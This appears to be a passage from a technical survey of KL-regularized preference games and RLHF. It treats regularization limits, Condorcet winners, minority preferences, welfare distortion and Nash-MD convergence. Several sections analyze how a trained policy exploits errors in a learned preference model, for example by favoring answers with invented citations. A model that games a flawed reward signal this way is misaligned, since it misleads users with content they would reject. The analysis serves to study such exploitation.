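The budget rule still gives a rough guide for the preference game, where the KL divergence is at most $1/(2\tau)$. With 300,000 comparisons, $\log M$ is 12.6 nats, which equals this ceiling at $\tau \approx 0.04$. At $\tau = 0.008$ the ceiling is 62.5 nats, and $\log M$ would reach that only with about $10^{27}$ comparisons. This estimate is loose because the rule comes from a model with normally distributed rewards, and the KL divergence at equilibrium may be far below the ceiling. But it suggests that at such a small $\tau$, the ceiling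 alone does not keep the policy within the range that realistic amounts of data can support.

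## What happens when the regularization is very strong or very weak?

The upper bound on the KL divergence, $1/(2\tau)$, grows without limit as $\tau$ shrinks, but with finitely many responses, the divergence of $\pi_\tau$ from $\mu$ stays bounded however weak the penalty is. Its size depends on the preferences and on $\mu$.

### A very strong penalty

When $\tau$ is large, the equilibrium stays close to $\mu$, and its small departure has a simple form. The identity for the log likelihood ratio contains the win rate of a response against $\pi_\tau$. The total variation distance between $\pi_\tau$ and $\mu$ is at most $1/(4\tau)$, so putting $\mu$ in place of $\pi_\tau$ as the opponent changes this win rate by at most $1/(4\tau)$. The same distance limits the margin by which $\pi_\tau$ beats $\mu$, which keeps the KL term in the identity below $1/(4\tau^2)$. Together these give

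$$\log\frac{\pi_\tau(y)}{\mu(y)} = \frac{P(y \succ \mu) - \tfrac12}{\tau} + e(y), \qquad |e(y)| \le \frac{1}{2\tau^2}.$$

At $\tau = 10$, the first term can be as large as 0.05, while the remainder is at most 0.005.

The first term compares each response with the fixed policy $\mu$, so it does not depend on the opponent. The best response to the reference has the same first-order form, as does the RLHF policy with $(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_\mu[r])/\beta$ on the right-hand side. A strongly regularized game is therefore close to scalar-reward training in which the reward is the win rate against $\mu$. Cycles in the preferences, which were the original reason for using a game, affect only the remainder.

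The policy also improves very little. To first order, its win rate against $\mu$ exceeds one half by the variance of $P(y \succ \mu)$ under $\mu$, divided by $\tau$. This variance is at most $1/12$, which it reaches when the responses form a fine-grained ranking and each always beats those below it. The equilibrium policy therefore wins at most about 58% of comparisons with the reference at $\tau = 1$, and less than 51% at $\tau = 10$.

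Regularization this strong limits the benefit of correct judgments as well as the harm from errors in $\hat P$. No response's probability falls by more than a factor of $e^{1/(2\tau)}$ relative to the reference. At $\tau = 10$, a dangerous answer keeps at least 95% of its reference frequency, even if $\hat P$ correctly predicts that it loses every comparison. Halving its frequency requires $\tau \le 0.72$, and a hundredfold reduction requires $\tau \le 0.11$. At the latter value, the upper limit on the likelihood ratio is about 10,000. In general, a penalty weak enough to let accurate comparisons cut a fault's frequency by a factor of $k$ also lets inaccurate ones raise a rare fault's frequency by a factor of nearly $k^2$ in the worst case.

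### A very weak penalty

Now let $\tau$ approach zero, with finitely many responses that all have positive probability under $\mu$. Let $\nu$ be any equilibrium policy of the unregularized game, so that no rival wins a majority against $\nu$. The guarantee for $\pi_\tau$ against a rival, applied to $\nu$, reads

$$P(\pi_\tau \succ \nu) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 - \tau\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\mu) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau\|\mu)\big].$$

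The left side is at most $\tfrac12$, so the bracket cannot be negative. This holds for every such $\nu$, and hence

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau\|\mu) \;\le\; \min_{\nu}\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\mu).$$

The regularized equilibrium is never farther from the reference than the closest unregularized equilibrium.

The limit follows from this bound. For any rival $\pi$, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu)$ is at most $\log(1/\mu_{\min})$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest reference probability of any response. No rival can therefore win more than $\tfrac12 + \tau\log(1/\mu_{\min})$ of its comparisons with $\pi_\tau$. The excess over one half disappears as $\tau$ shrinks, so any policy that $\pi_\tau$ approaches must be an unregularized equilibrium. By the bound above, it must also be the equilibrium closest to $\mu$. Only one equilibrium is closest, because the equilibria form a convex set and the KL divergence is strictly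 convex, so $\pi_\tau$ converges to it.

The equilibrium's KL divergence from $\mu$ also never increases as the penalty gets stronger. This follows from adding the guarantees that the equilibria at two values of $\tau$ have against each other.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) proves a similar approximation result for game-playing algorithms, with an error proportional to the strength of the penalty. For language models the constant of proportionality can be large, so a tiny $\tau$ may still be far from the limit. For example, if $\mu$ gives a 50-token summary a probability of $e^{-60}$, then at $\tau = 0.008$ the bound allows a policy that always writes this summary to win up to 98% of comparisons with $\pi_\tau$.

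### How the reference breaks ties

If $\mu$ gives every option positive probability, the limit depends on $\mu$ only when the unregularized game has more than one equilibrium. Suppose that A and B tie with each other and beat everything else. Every mixture of the two is then an equilibrium, and the limit is the one closest to $\mu$, which keeps A and B in their reference proportions. Similarly, *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026) shows that, in the coordination games it studies, the choice of regularizing function determines which of the original equilibria the regularized one lies near.

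Scalar-reward RLHF has a similar limit. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $\mu(y)e^{r(y)/\beta}$ concentrates on the responses with the highest reward, in their reference proportions. When the Bradley–Terry model holds and both methods have accurate preferences, the same responses tie for the top in the game, so the two limits coincide.

If preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, the game and RLHF can have different limits as regularization weakens, even when the preferences contain no cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two of five labelers rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other three rank them C, A, B. C beats each of the others by three votes to two, so the game's policy ends up always giving C. But A wins all five votes against B, which gives A the highest average win rate and the highest fitted reward, so RLHF ends up always giving A.

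A response that beats every other one, like C here, is a *Condorcet winner*. When one exists, the limit depends only on whether its preference probabilities are above or below one half. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the unregularized game selects the Condorcet winner as long as the learned model predicts the right majority for every pair, even if it gets the sizes of those majorities wrong. But if $\hat P$ wrongly favors a flawed response over every alternative, that response becomes the Condorcet winner of the learned game, and the limit policy always gives it.

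Tie-breaking by the reference is fragile for the same reason. Suppose people are indifferent between responses A and B, and $\mu$ gives A 99% of the time and B 1%. With an exact tie, $\pi_\tau = \mu$ for every $\tau$. But if $\hat P$ puts B's chance of winning at 51%, the policy approaches giving B every time as $\tau$ goes to 0. B's share is only 3.4% at $\tau = 0.008$, but 99.6% at $\tau = 0.001$. Learned models seldom produce exact ties, so the reference's influence near a tie depends on $\tau$ being large compared with the error.

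### A cycle and a clear winner

Two examples show how different the distance to the limit can be. In the first, the preferences are those of rock–paper–scissors: paper always beats rock, scissors always beats paper, and rock always beats scissors. The reference policy gives the three with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The only unregularized equilibrium is the even mixture, and its divergence from $\mu$ is

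$$\tfrac13\log\frac{1/3}{0.8} + \tfrac23\log\frac{1/3}{0.1} \approx 0.51 \text{ nats}.$$

No equilibrium of the regularized game can exceed this, however small $\tau$ is.

The second example is the earlier game in which one response always beats the others, which tie with each other. The reference policy gives the winner a probability of $10^{-6}$. The limit policy always chooses the winner, and its divergence from the reference is $\log 10^6 \approx 13.8$ nats.

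| $\tau$ | Rock, paper, scissors | KL in the cycle (nats) | Share of the clear winner | KL with a clear winner (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78%, 14%, 7% | 0.01 | 0.00016% | under 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 39%, 42%, 19% | 0.45 | 0.015% | 0.0006 |
| 0.05 | 35%, 39%, 26% | 0.50 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 0.02 | 34%, 36%, 30% | 0.51 | 99.999% | 13.8 |
| 0.008 | 33%, 34%, 32% | 0.51 | almost 100% | 13.8 |

In the cycle, the policy has made most of its move away from $\mu$ by $\tau = 0.1$, and a weaker penalty changes little. The opponent keeps it from moving further. Paper does well against a reference that mostly gives rock, but as paper becomes common, scissors becomes a better reply, so paper's share first rises and then falls. RLHF has no opponent to limit the policy this way. If the reference supplies the comparison data, paper has the highest average win rate, 85%, and hence the highest fitted reward.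 In the limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, the RLHF policy always gives paper, at a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from $\mu$, and loses every comparison with a policy that always gives scissors.

The cycle keeps the policy close to $\mu$ whether or not the preferences in it are accurate. If $\hat P$ is wrong about the cycle and scissors is in fact a harmful answer, its share still rises only from 10% to about a third. But a developer cannot rely on a cycle to limit the effect of an error, because the overrated response may be one that nothing else beats under $\hat P$, and then the result is the one in the second example.

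A small measured divergence is also poor evidence of a strong penalty. At $\tau = 0.05$, the divergence is lower when one response is a clear winner than when preferences form a cycle, but a somewhat weaker penalty lets the winning response dominate the policy.

### Very large sets of responses

With infinitely many responses, there may be no unregularized equilibrium for $\pi_\tau$ to approach. Suppose responses form a ranking with no top, and each response always beats every response below it. Any policy then loses almost every comparison to a policy that picks responses from far enough up the ranking.

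The regularized game still has an equilibrium, which can be computed exactly when the ranking is continuous. Give each response a percentile $u$, the fraction of reference responses that it beats, and let $F(u)$ be the fraction of equilibrium responses below that percentile. A response at percentile $u$ beats the equilibrium with probability $F(u)$, so the fixed-point formula becomes a differential equation, $F'(u) = C\,e^{F(u)/\tau}$, where $C$ is a constant. Its solution is

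$$F(u) = -\tau\log\big(1 - u\,(1 - e^{-1/\tau})\big).$$

Setting $F(u) = \tfrac12$ shows that half of the equilibrium's responses come from approximately the top $e^{-1/(2\tau)}$ of the reference distribution. At $\tau = 0.1$, this is the top 0.7%. At $\tau = 0.008$, it is the top $7 \times 10^{-28}$. The divergence from $\mu$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau\|\mu) = \frac{1}{2\tau} - \log\frac1\tau + \log\big(1 - e^{-1/\tau}\big),$$

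which is 57.7 nats at $\tau = 0.008$, close to the general ceiling of 62.5. Here a weaker penalty always sends the policy farther into the tail, where the data contain nothing comparable. If $\hat P$ ranks responses wrongly anywhere beyond the range of the data, the policy eventually reaches that region.

The unregularized game may also have an equilibrium whose KL divergence from $\mu$ is infinite. If a continuous ranking has a single best response and $\mu$ gives that response zero probability, the unregularized game selects it, but every regularized equilibrium gives it zero probability.

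A language model with a maximum length has finitely many responses, so the limit theorem applies. But Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the number of responses can reach the vocabulary size raised to the power of the length. For the small model OPT-1.3B, with 50,272 tokens, there are about $10^{235}$ possible texts of 50 tokens. The closest unregularized equilibrium can therefore be hundreds of nats from the reference policy. Even if the 500-token text described earlier, with a reference probability of $e^{-602}$, beats everything else, it becomes the usual answer only once $\tau$ falls below 0.0008. At the values of $\tau$ that developers use, the endless ranking may be a better guide to long responses than the finite limit.

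### Between the extremes

The regularization strength $\tau$ sets the penalty for diverging from the reference policy $\mu$. Each nat of divergence cancels a win-rate gain of 0.8 percentage points at $\tau = 0.008$ and 10 points at $\tau = 0.1$. If a response has a fixed lead in win rate over the others, the regularized policy gives it more than half the probability when that lead, divided by $\tau$, exceeds the log-odds against the response under $\mu$. The same $\tau$ can therefore keep a rare response below half while letting a common one with the same lead exceed it.

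Developers choose the coefficient by trying several values. For their RLHF baseline, Munos and colleagues tried five values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.2 and selected 0.05. For the game, they chose $\tau = 0.008$. Under the conversion $\beta = 4\tau$, which equalizes the response to weak preferences, $\beta = 0.05$ corresponds to $\tau = 0.0125$, so the two searches ended at penalties of similar strength for one task and one reference model. Neither value comes from a theorem, and a different preference model or a longer training run could require a different value.

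Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, object to such a compromise. A stronger penalty makes their algorithm converge faster, but it moves the equilibrium away from that of the original game, which they identify with true human preferences. They therefore replace the reference policy during training. Their objection is sound when the preference function is accurate, but when the function is only an estimate, the original game's equilibrium includes the full effect of the estimate's errors, and some distance from that equilibrium may be desirable.

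### Minority preferences

Moving away from the unregularized solution does not guarantee a fair balance of opinions either. Xiao and colleagues show that the KL penalty in RLHF passes on the reference policy's imbalances even if the reward model is perfect. Their standard of fairness is *preference matching*, which requires the policy to give each response with probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. With two possible responses, if people prefer one 70% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model, the policy should give that response 70% of the time and the other 30%.

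At $\beta = 1$, RLHF multiplies the reference odds by the preference odds, so a balanced reference produces the desired 70–30 split. If the reference gives the majority's choice 90% of the time, the odds become $9 \times \tfrac73 = 21$ and the minority's choice falls to 4.5%. A weaker penalty adds further distortion. At $\beta = 0.1$, even a balanced reference leads to a 99.98% share for the majority's choice. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the policy virtually ignores minority preferences, *preference collapse*. They also show that other penalties from the same family of divergences don't remove the reference's bias.

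To see how common extreme imbalances are, they sampled pairs of responses from reference models based on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. One response in a pair was often vastly more probable than the other, although the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suggest that differences in length may be responsible, since the probability of a text shrinks with each token. This weakens the evidence for a loss of minority opinions, because a viewpoint can appear in a vast number of texts, and a long text can be much less probable than a short one even if the viewpoints they express are equally common.

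Xiao and colleagues' remedy drops the reference and rewards entropy instead, which in theory gives preference matching. In practice, the OPT model then produced unreadable text, with a perplexity (a measure of how improbable each token is) above 2,300, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. Most possible strings are meaningless, and the reward model doesn't reliably give them low scores. The reference transmits the bias but also keeps the text readable, so they brought it back for improbable text and used the entropy reward only where the reference probability exceeds a threshold. In the best setting for OPT, this lowered the divergence between the policy's and the reward model's preferences from 1.16 to 0.68. Perplexity rose slightly, from 6.81 to 7.08, and entropy fell from 1.85 to 1.71, so better matching did not make the output more varied.

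The regularized game's equilibrium also multiplies the reference odds by a factor, so it inherits the reference's imbalances in the same way. For two responses with a 51–49 preference and an even reference, $\tau = 0.008$ gives a 78–22 split. If the reference already gives the majority's choice 90% of the time, the split becomes 97–3. Even with an even reference, no single $\tau$ makes the split match every preference. Matching a 70–30 preference requires $\tau = 0.24$, and matching a 90–10 preference requires $\tau = 0.18$. More broadly, Shi and colleagues prove that in games without a penalty, no smooth, learnable transformation of pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a target distribution, even when Bradley–Terry holds.

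The weak limit preserves some variety when there is no Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues prove that, barring ties, the unregularized equilibrium then mixes at least three responses, all from the smallest group whose members each beat everything outside it. They also show that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses $n$ grows, if labelers' rankings are drawn at random from a broad family of distributions. With three labelers, its probability shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. But the mixed responses could all be different wordings of the majority's view, in which case the policy would avoid collapse in the formal sense and still leave the minority out.

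## Does playing against an opponent protect more than beating the reference policy?

The best response to the reference maximizes the win rate against $\mu$ minus the KL penalty. Its opponent never changes, so it has an explicit formula:

$$\pi_{\text{BR}}(y) = \frac{\mu(y)\,e^{P(y \succ \mu)/\tau}}{Z}.$$

The regularized equilibrium has the same form, with $\pi_\tau$ in place of $\mu$ in the exponent. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) distinguishes the *reference*, which the KL penalty keeps the trained policy close to, from the *challenger*, whose responses the trained policy's are compared against. Both methods use $\mu$ as the reference and differ only in the challenger. The same likelihood-ratio bounds hold for both methods, so the bounds give no reason to prefer either.

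*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual motive for the game, which is that its equilibrium may be more robust and less specific to the policy that generated the data. Whether the equilibrium is also more robust to errors in $\hat P$ depends on which comparisons $\hat P$ gets wrong.

### A flaw that another response exposes

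Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a plain answer $a$, an answer $h$ that adds invented citations, and a response $g$ that warns that such citations don't exist. The reference policy gives them with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The preference model wrongly predicts that $h$ always beats $a$, when in fact $a$ always beats $h$. It correctly predicts that $g$ always beats $h$ and that $a$ and $g$ tie.

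Let $a$, $h$ and $g$ also stand for the equilibrium probabilities of the three responses. Under $\hat P$, the win rates against the equilibrium are $(a+g)/2$ for the usual response, $a + h/2$ for the flawed one and $(a+g)/2 + h$ for the alternative. Subtracting the first from each of the others, and using $a+h+g=1$, reduces the fixed-point formula to

$$\log\frac{h}{a} = \log\frac{\mu_h}{\mu_a} + \frac{\tfrac12 - g}{\tau}, \qquad \log\frac{g}{a} = \log\frac{\mu_g}{\mu_a} + \frac{h}{\tau}.$$

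The flawed response gains on the usual one only while $g$ is below one half, and the alternative gains in proportion to how common the flaw is. For the best response to the reference, $g$ and $h$ on the right-hand sides stay at their reference value of 0.01, so the flawed response keeps nearly its full advantage.

| $\tau$ | Flaw $h$, equilibrium | Alternative $g$, equilibrium | Flaw $h$, best response to $\mu$ | True win rate against $\mu$, equilibrium | True win rate against $\mu$, best response |
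|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 49.7% | 49.7% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 1.5% | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 29% | 11% | 58% | 36% | 22% |
| 0.05 | 21% | 31% | 99.5% | 40% | 0.8% |
| 0.02 | 9% | 44% | almost 100% | 46% | 0.5% |
| 0.008 | 3.7% | 48% | almost 100% | 49% | 0.5% |

The two methods barely differ under a strong penalty, as their shared first-order form implies. As the penalty weakens, the best response to the reference puts increasing weight on the flaw. In the game, the flaw's share peaks at about 29% near $\tau = 0.1$ and then falls, because $g$ does well by beating $h$ when $h$ is common, and $h$ stops doing well as $g$ spreads. Weaker regularization can therefore reduce exploitation even as the policy moves farther from the reference. As $\tau$ drops from 0.1 to 0.02, the equilibrium's KL divergence from $\mu$ rises from 0.96 to 1.52 nats while the flaw's share falls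 by two thirds.

The flaw disappears as $\tau$ goes to zero, but slowly. Without a penalty, the equilibria of this game are all the mixtures of $a$ and $g$ that give $g$ at least half the time. The one closest to $\mu$ is the even split, 1.62 nats away. To become as common as $a$, $g$ must overcome a 98-to-1 disadvantage under the reference policy, and its only advantage over $a$ is that it beats $h$. The equilibrium therefore still produces $h$ with probability of roughly $\tau\log 98$, or $4.6\tau$. This is below the reference policy's 1% only when $\tau$ is below about 0.0022.

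A developer who weakens the penalty gradually would also see the flaw become more common before it recedes. Its share exceeds 10% for all $\tau$ between about 0.2 and 0.022, and a developer who stopped at 0.1 because the flaw had tripled since 0.2 would be near the worst point. Choosing by estimated win rate against $\mu$ would also favor the wrong policy. At $\tau = 0.02$ that rate is 98.5% for the best response to the reference and 54% for the equilibrium, although readers prefer the equilibrium policy by a wide margin.

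The alternative has to be common enough under $\mu$ that the penalty doesn't keep the policy from producing it. If the reference policy produces $g$ once in a million responses instead of once in a hundred, the equilibrium policy produces the flaw 71% of the time at $\tau = 0.05$, 28% at $\tau = 0.02$ and 11% at $\tau = 0.008$.

### How much depends on one comparison

The protection depends on $\hat P$ being right about $g$ against $h$. If $\hat P$ is also wrong about this pair, so that $h$ beats everything, the protection disappears and the two methods have the same solution, as in the earlier example of a flaw that always wins.

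A smaller error can be enough for the flaw to dominate. If $\hat P$ gives $g$ a 60% chance of beating $h$, instead of certainty, the flaw's equilibrium share at $\tau = 0.02$ is 21%. If the estimate falls to 40%, the share is 99%. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the transition becomes a jump at 50%, so the flaw's share approaches zero if the estimate is 51% and 100% if it is 49%.

In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) call this vulnerability *fragile consensus*. A policy can look optimal because of margins too small to distinguish from noise, and a small change in the estimated preferences can then reverse which response dominates. They object that standard preference games assume the learned preference model is correct, and they propose choosing the policy that performs best in the worst case over both opponents and a set of plausible preference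 models.

### An opponent can also make exploitation worse

The earlier example with a real improvement gives the opposite result. In it, $\mu$ gives a good response 1% of the time and a flawed one 10,000 times less often. $\hat P$ correctly ranks the good response above ordinary text but wrongly ranks the flawed one above both. At $\tau = 0.05$, the regularized equilibrium gives the flawed response 38% of the time and wins 56% of comparisons with the reference under the true preferences.

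The best response to the reference produces the flawed response 0.01% of the time, and its true win rate is 99%. Both the good response and the flawed one beat ordinary text almost every time under $\hat P$, so their estimated win rates against $\mu$ differ by only half a percentage point. The good response is 10,000 times as likely as the flawed one under the reference policy, and it keeps nearly all of that lead because the difference in win rates is so small. The flawed response would overtake it only at a $\tau$ below about 0.0005. In the game, however, the good response soon becomes the response to beat, and the flawed response earns a large reward for beating it, entirely because of an error in $\hat P$.

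Each method is exposed to errors in the comparisons it uses. The best response to the reference uses comparisons between a candidate and ordinary text from $\mu$, while the game uses comparisons between the trained policy's own responses, which may be unlike anything in the data. Playing against an opponent helps when $\hat P$ scores a flawed response too high against ordinary text but correctly against some better response. It does harm when $\hat P$ scores the first improved responses correctly but then scores a flawed response above them. Munos and colleagues found best-response training weaker than self-play in their experiments, but these two cases give no reason to expect that in general.

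### The comparison data can choose the opponent

In practice, the two objectives can differ only in where the training pairs come from. IPO, which has a bounded payoff and a fixed opponent, trains on labeled pairs with a squared loss. The loss pushes the difference in log likelihood ratio between the winner and the loser toward $1/(2\tau)$. If $y$ beats $y'$ with probability $P$, it is the winner in a fraction $P$ of the labels, so the average target for $y$ over $y'$ is $(P - \tfrac12)/\tau$. The best fit over all pairs then makes the log likelihood ratio of $y$ equal to its win rate divided by $\tau$, plus a constant. This win rate is measured against whichever policy supplied the pairs.

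Pairs from $\mu$ therefore lead to the best response to the reference. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the same loss leads to the regularized equilibrium if the pairs come from the current policy and a preference model labels them during training. They call this version online IPO and show that its average update equals that of self-play in the game. Fresh pairs don't make every method solve the game, however. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the ordinary RLHF solution is a stationary point of DPO whether the pairs are old or new.

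A fixed opponent can also differ from the reference policy. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the solution of IPO as an explicit function of the preferences, the sampling policy and the reference, so each can vary separately. In the three-response example, this solution shifts the log-odds of the flaw over the usual response by $(\tfrac12 - \nu_g)/\tau$, where $\nu_g$ is the share of $g$ in the comparison pool. The shift is zero at any $\tau$ if $g$ makes up half the pool, and if its share is larger, the flaw becomes less likely relative to the usual response.

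A well-chosen fixed opponent can thus protect against this flaw better than self-play does at $\tau = 0.1$, but someone has to know beforehand which response exposes the flaw. Self-play can find that response without this knowledge, provided that comparisons with it under $\hat P$ reveal the flaw.

### A guarantee about average welfare

Another argument for the game is about how well it serves people who disagree. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this by *distortion*, a concept from voting theory. They assume each person assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1, and ask how much average utility a method loses because it uses only comparisons. Distortion is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method chooses, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 2 means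 the method always achieves at least half of that highest average utility.

In this model, each person has their own utility function $u$ and follows a Bradley–Terry model, preferring $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa\,[u(y) - u(y')])$. $\kappa$ is the same for everyone and measures how reliably people pick the response they value more. Utilities can differ arbitrarily between people, so the population need not follow a Bradley–Terry model, and majority preferences can form cycles.

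For the regularized game, the guarantee follows from the inequality that defines the equilibrium. Against any rival $\pi$ whose KL divergence from $\mu$ is no larger than its own, $\pi_\tau$ wins at least half of all comparisons. Gölz and colleagues then convert win rates into utilities. For utility gaps between 0 and 1, the excess of the win probability over one half lies below the line with slope $\kappa/4$, which touches the logistic curve at zero, and above the line with slope $\sigma(\kappa) - \tfrac12$, which joins its endpoints. Writing $U$ for average utility, this gives

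$$P^*(\pi_\tau \succ \pi) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{4}\,U(\pi_\tau) - \big(\sigma(\kappa) - \tfrac12\big)\,U(\pi).$$

The left side is at least zero, so

$$\frac{U(\pi)}{U(\pi_\tau)} \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1 + e^{-\kappa}}{1 - e^{-\kappa}}.$$

If people choose a worthless response over an ideal one 1% of the time, $\kappa$ is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34. The equilibrium then achieves at least 43% of the best average utility of any policy no farther from $\mu$. Halpern and colleagues report this welfare guarantee for any reference policy and regularization strength. No method has a better worst-case factor if each person supplies only one comparison.

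The benchmark makes the result less impressive when the penalty is strong. A policy equal to $\mu$ satisfies the guarantee trivially, since the only rival at distance zero is $\mu$ itself. The theorem concerns how well a method performs given how far it moves from $\mu$, and it gives no reason to choose one $\tau$ over another.

### Why RLHF can do much worse

RLHF has no comparable guarantee. Without a KL limit, its distortion is at least roughly $\kappa$ for large $\kappa$, which is about twice the game's distortion, and at most on the order of $\kappa^2$. Gölz and colleagues construct problems with a KL limit in which RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with $\kappa$.

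A numerical version of their construction has $\kappa = 10$ and three responses, A, B and C. Almost everyone values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while one person in 5,000 values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. C wins nearly every comparison, but because of that small minority, B beats C slightly more often than A does (0.025% of the time versus 0.022%). If nearly all the comparison data involve C, B gets a higher fitted reward than A, even though A beats B 73% of the time.

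Now suppose the reference policy chooses A and B half the time each and C almost never. Within a KL limit of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, a policy can shift nearly all its probability to A or to B but can hardly raise C. RLHF chooses B, whose average utility of 0.0002 is 500 times lower than A's 0.1, while the game's bound for this $\kappa$ limits the loss to a factor of 5. The game avoids this mistake because it compares A and B directly.

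The construction needs comparison data very unlike the reference policy's responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the comparisons come from $\mu$ itself, beyond the lower bound of roughly $\kappa$. They show that if the two responses in each pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit for any $\kappa$, whereas the game's guarantee still holds.

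### What the welfare guarantee assumes

Even with perfect data, the game can lose much welfare, because its outcome depends mostly on how many people prefer a response and much less on how strongly they prefer it. In a population adapted from an example by Vojnović, a quarter of people value A at 1, B at 0 and C at 0.05. The rest value A at 0, B at 1/6 and C at 1/12. With $\kappa = 6$, B wins 55% of comparisons with A and 57% with C, so the game without a penalty always selects B. The average utility of B is 0.125, half that of A. RLHF with comparisons spread evenly over the three responses also converges to B as its penalty goes to zero.

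The bound gets worse as people become more reliable, because a person who nearly always picks the better response reveals very little about how much better it is. The bound is 1.08 at $\kappa = 1$ and 5 at $\kappa = 10$.

A policy that does well on average can also serve some groups badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that the guarantee for the whole population does not extend to groups within it. If 60% of people value only one response and 40% value only another, the game without a penalty always gives the first, which maximizes average utility but leaves the minority with nothing. Their method learns a single policy by keeping a mixture of responses for each group and combining the mixtures of all the groups a person belongs to. With enough data, it achieves the same worst-case bound for every group. In a test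 based on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08 for their method and 1.28 for the ordinary game.

The most important assumption for preference hacking is that the game uses the true win rates. If it uses a learned $\hat P$ that is within $\varepsilon$ of $P^*$ on every pair, the equilibrium still wins at least $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$ of true comparisons against the same rivals. By the argument above, this error lowers the guaranteed average utility by at most $4\varepsilon/\kappa$, or 0.04 when $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\kappa = 4.6$. If the error isn't bounded on every pair, the guarantee can fail completely. For example, if people value $a$ and $g$ at 1 and $h$ at 0, but $\hat P$ rates $h$ above both, a weakly regularized equilibrium has an average utility near zero, compared with 0.99 for the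 reference policy.

We cannot tell from the average accuracy of $\hat P$ which case applies. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) measure a preference model's error as the root-mean-square error over pairs drawn from the reference policy. In the three-response example, this error is 0.1400 when $\hat P$ is wrong only about $h$ against $a$, and 0.1407 when it is also completely wrong about $h$ against $g$, a pair that $\mu$ produces twice in 10,000 draws. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the probability that the equilibrium policy gives the flawed response approaches 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

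## What happens to the guarantee when the reference policy is updated during training?

The bounds on $\pi_\tau$ assume that training reaches the regularized equilibrium and that the reference policy $\mu$ stays fixed. Algorithms with a fixed reference differ in how quickly they approach $\pi_\tau$. Other algorithms replace the reference during training so that the policy can keep moving away from the original $\mu$.

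### Nash-MD, step by step

Each step of Nash-MD, the algorithm from Munos and colleagues, starts by blending the current policy $\pi_t$ with the reference. The blend is a *geometric mixture*, a weighted average of log-probabilities:

$$\pi_t^\mu(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta_t\tau}\,\mu(y)^{\eta_t\tau},$$

where $\eta_t$ is the step size. The policy then improves against this blend:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t^\mu(y)\,e^{\eta_t P(y \succ \pi_t^\mu)}.$$

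A geometric mixture favors responses that are likely under both the current policy and $\mu$. Suppose there are only two possible responses, and the current policy gives the first one half the time, while $\mu$ gives it once in a million. If $\mu$ has a weight of one eighth, the geometric mixture gives the first response 15% of the time, whereas an ordinary average of the two policies would give it 44%.

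The proof shows that each step multiplies the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau\|\pi_t)$ by at most $1-\eta_t\tau$ and adds at most $2\eta_t^2$. With a constant step size, the second term leaves an error that never disappears. The theorem therefore uses shrinking steps, $\eta_t = 2/(\tau(t+2))$, which gives the bound quoted earlier:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau\|\pi_T) \le \frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)}.$$

Under this schedule, the weight on $\mu$ in the blend is $2/(t+2)$. This weight is 1 at the first step, which therefore produces exactly the best response to the reference. The opponent then changes gradually from $\mu$ to the current policy.

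After 10,000 steps at $\tau = 0.008$, the bound is still 12.5 nats, which allows a policy very different from $\pi_\tau$. A policy that matched $\pi_\tau$ in only four responses per million, and otherwise wrote text that $\pi_\tau$ almost never produces, would satisfy it. Before training starts, the divergence is at most $1/(2\tau) = 62.5$ nats, and for the first 2,000 steps the theorem's bound is no tighter than that. These figures are worst cases, and actual training may do much better.

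The version for language models may also have a different target, because it keeps the weight on $\mu$ in the opponent constant. In the theorem, this weight falls to one eighth after 14 steps and continues toward zero. With a constant weight, training can settle only at a policy that is the best reply to its own blend with $\mu$, which is generally not $\pi_\tau$. In the summarization experiments, the policy trained with a constant weight of one eighth beat pure self-play in 59% of comparisons and the best response to $\mu$ in 84%, with PaLM 2 Large as the judge. Munos and colleagues leave a shrinking weight to future work.

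### Other methods with a fixed reference

*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO; Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) avoids the blended opponent, which is hard to sample from. INPO has the same target $\pi_\tau$ and nearly the same update, but the policy plays against its current self. In each round, the policy generates pairs of responses, a preference model picks the winners, and a squared loss fits the next policy to those picks. The loss needs only the winner of each pair, not an estimate of any response's win rate.

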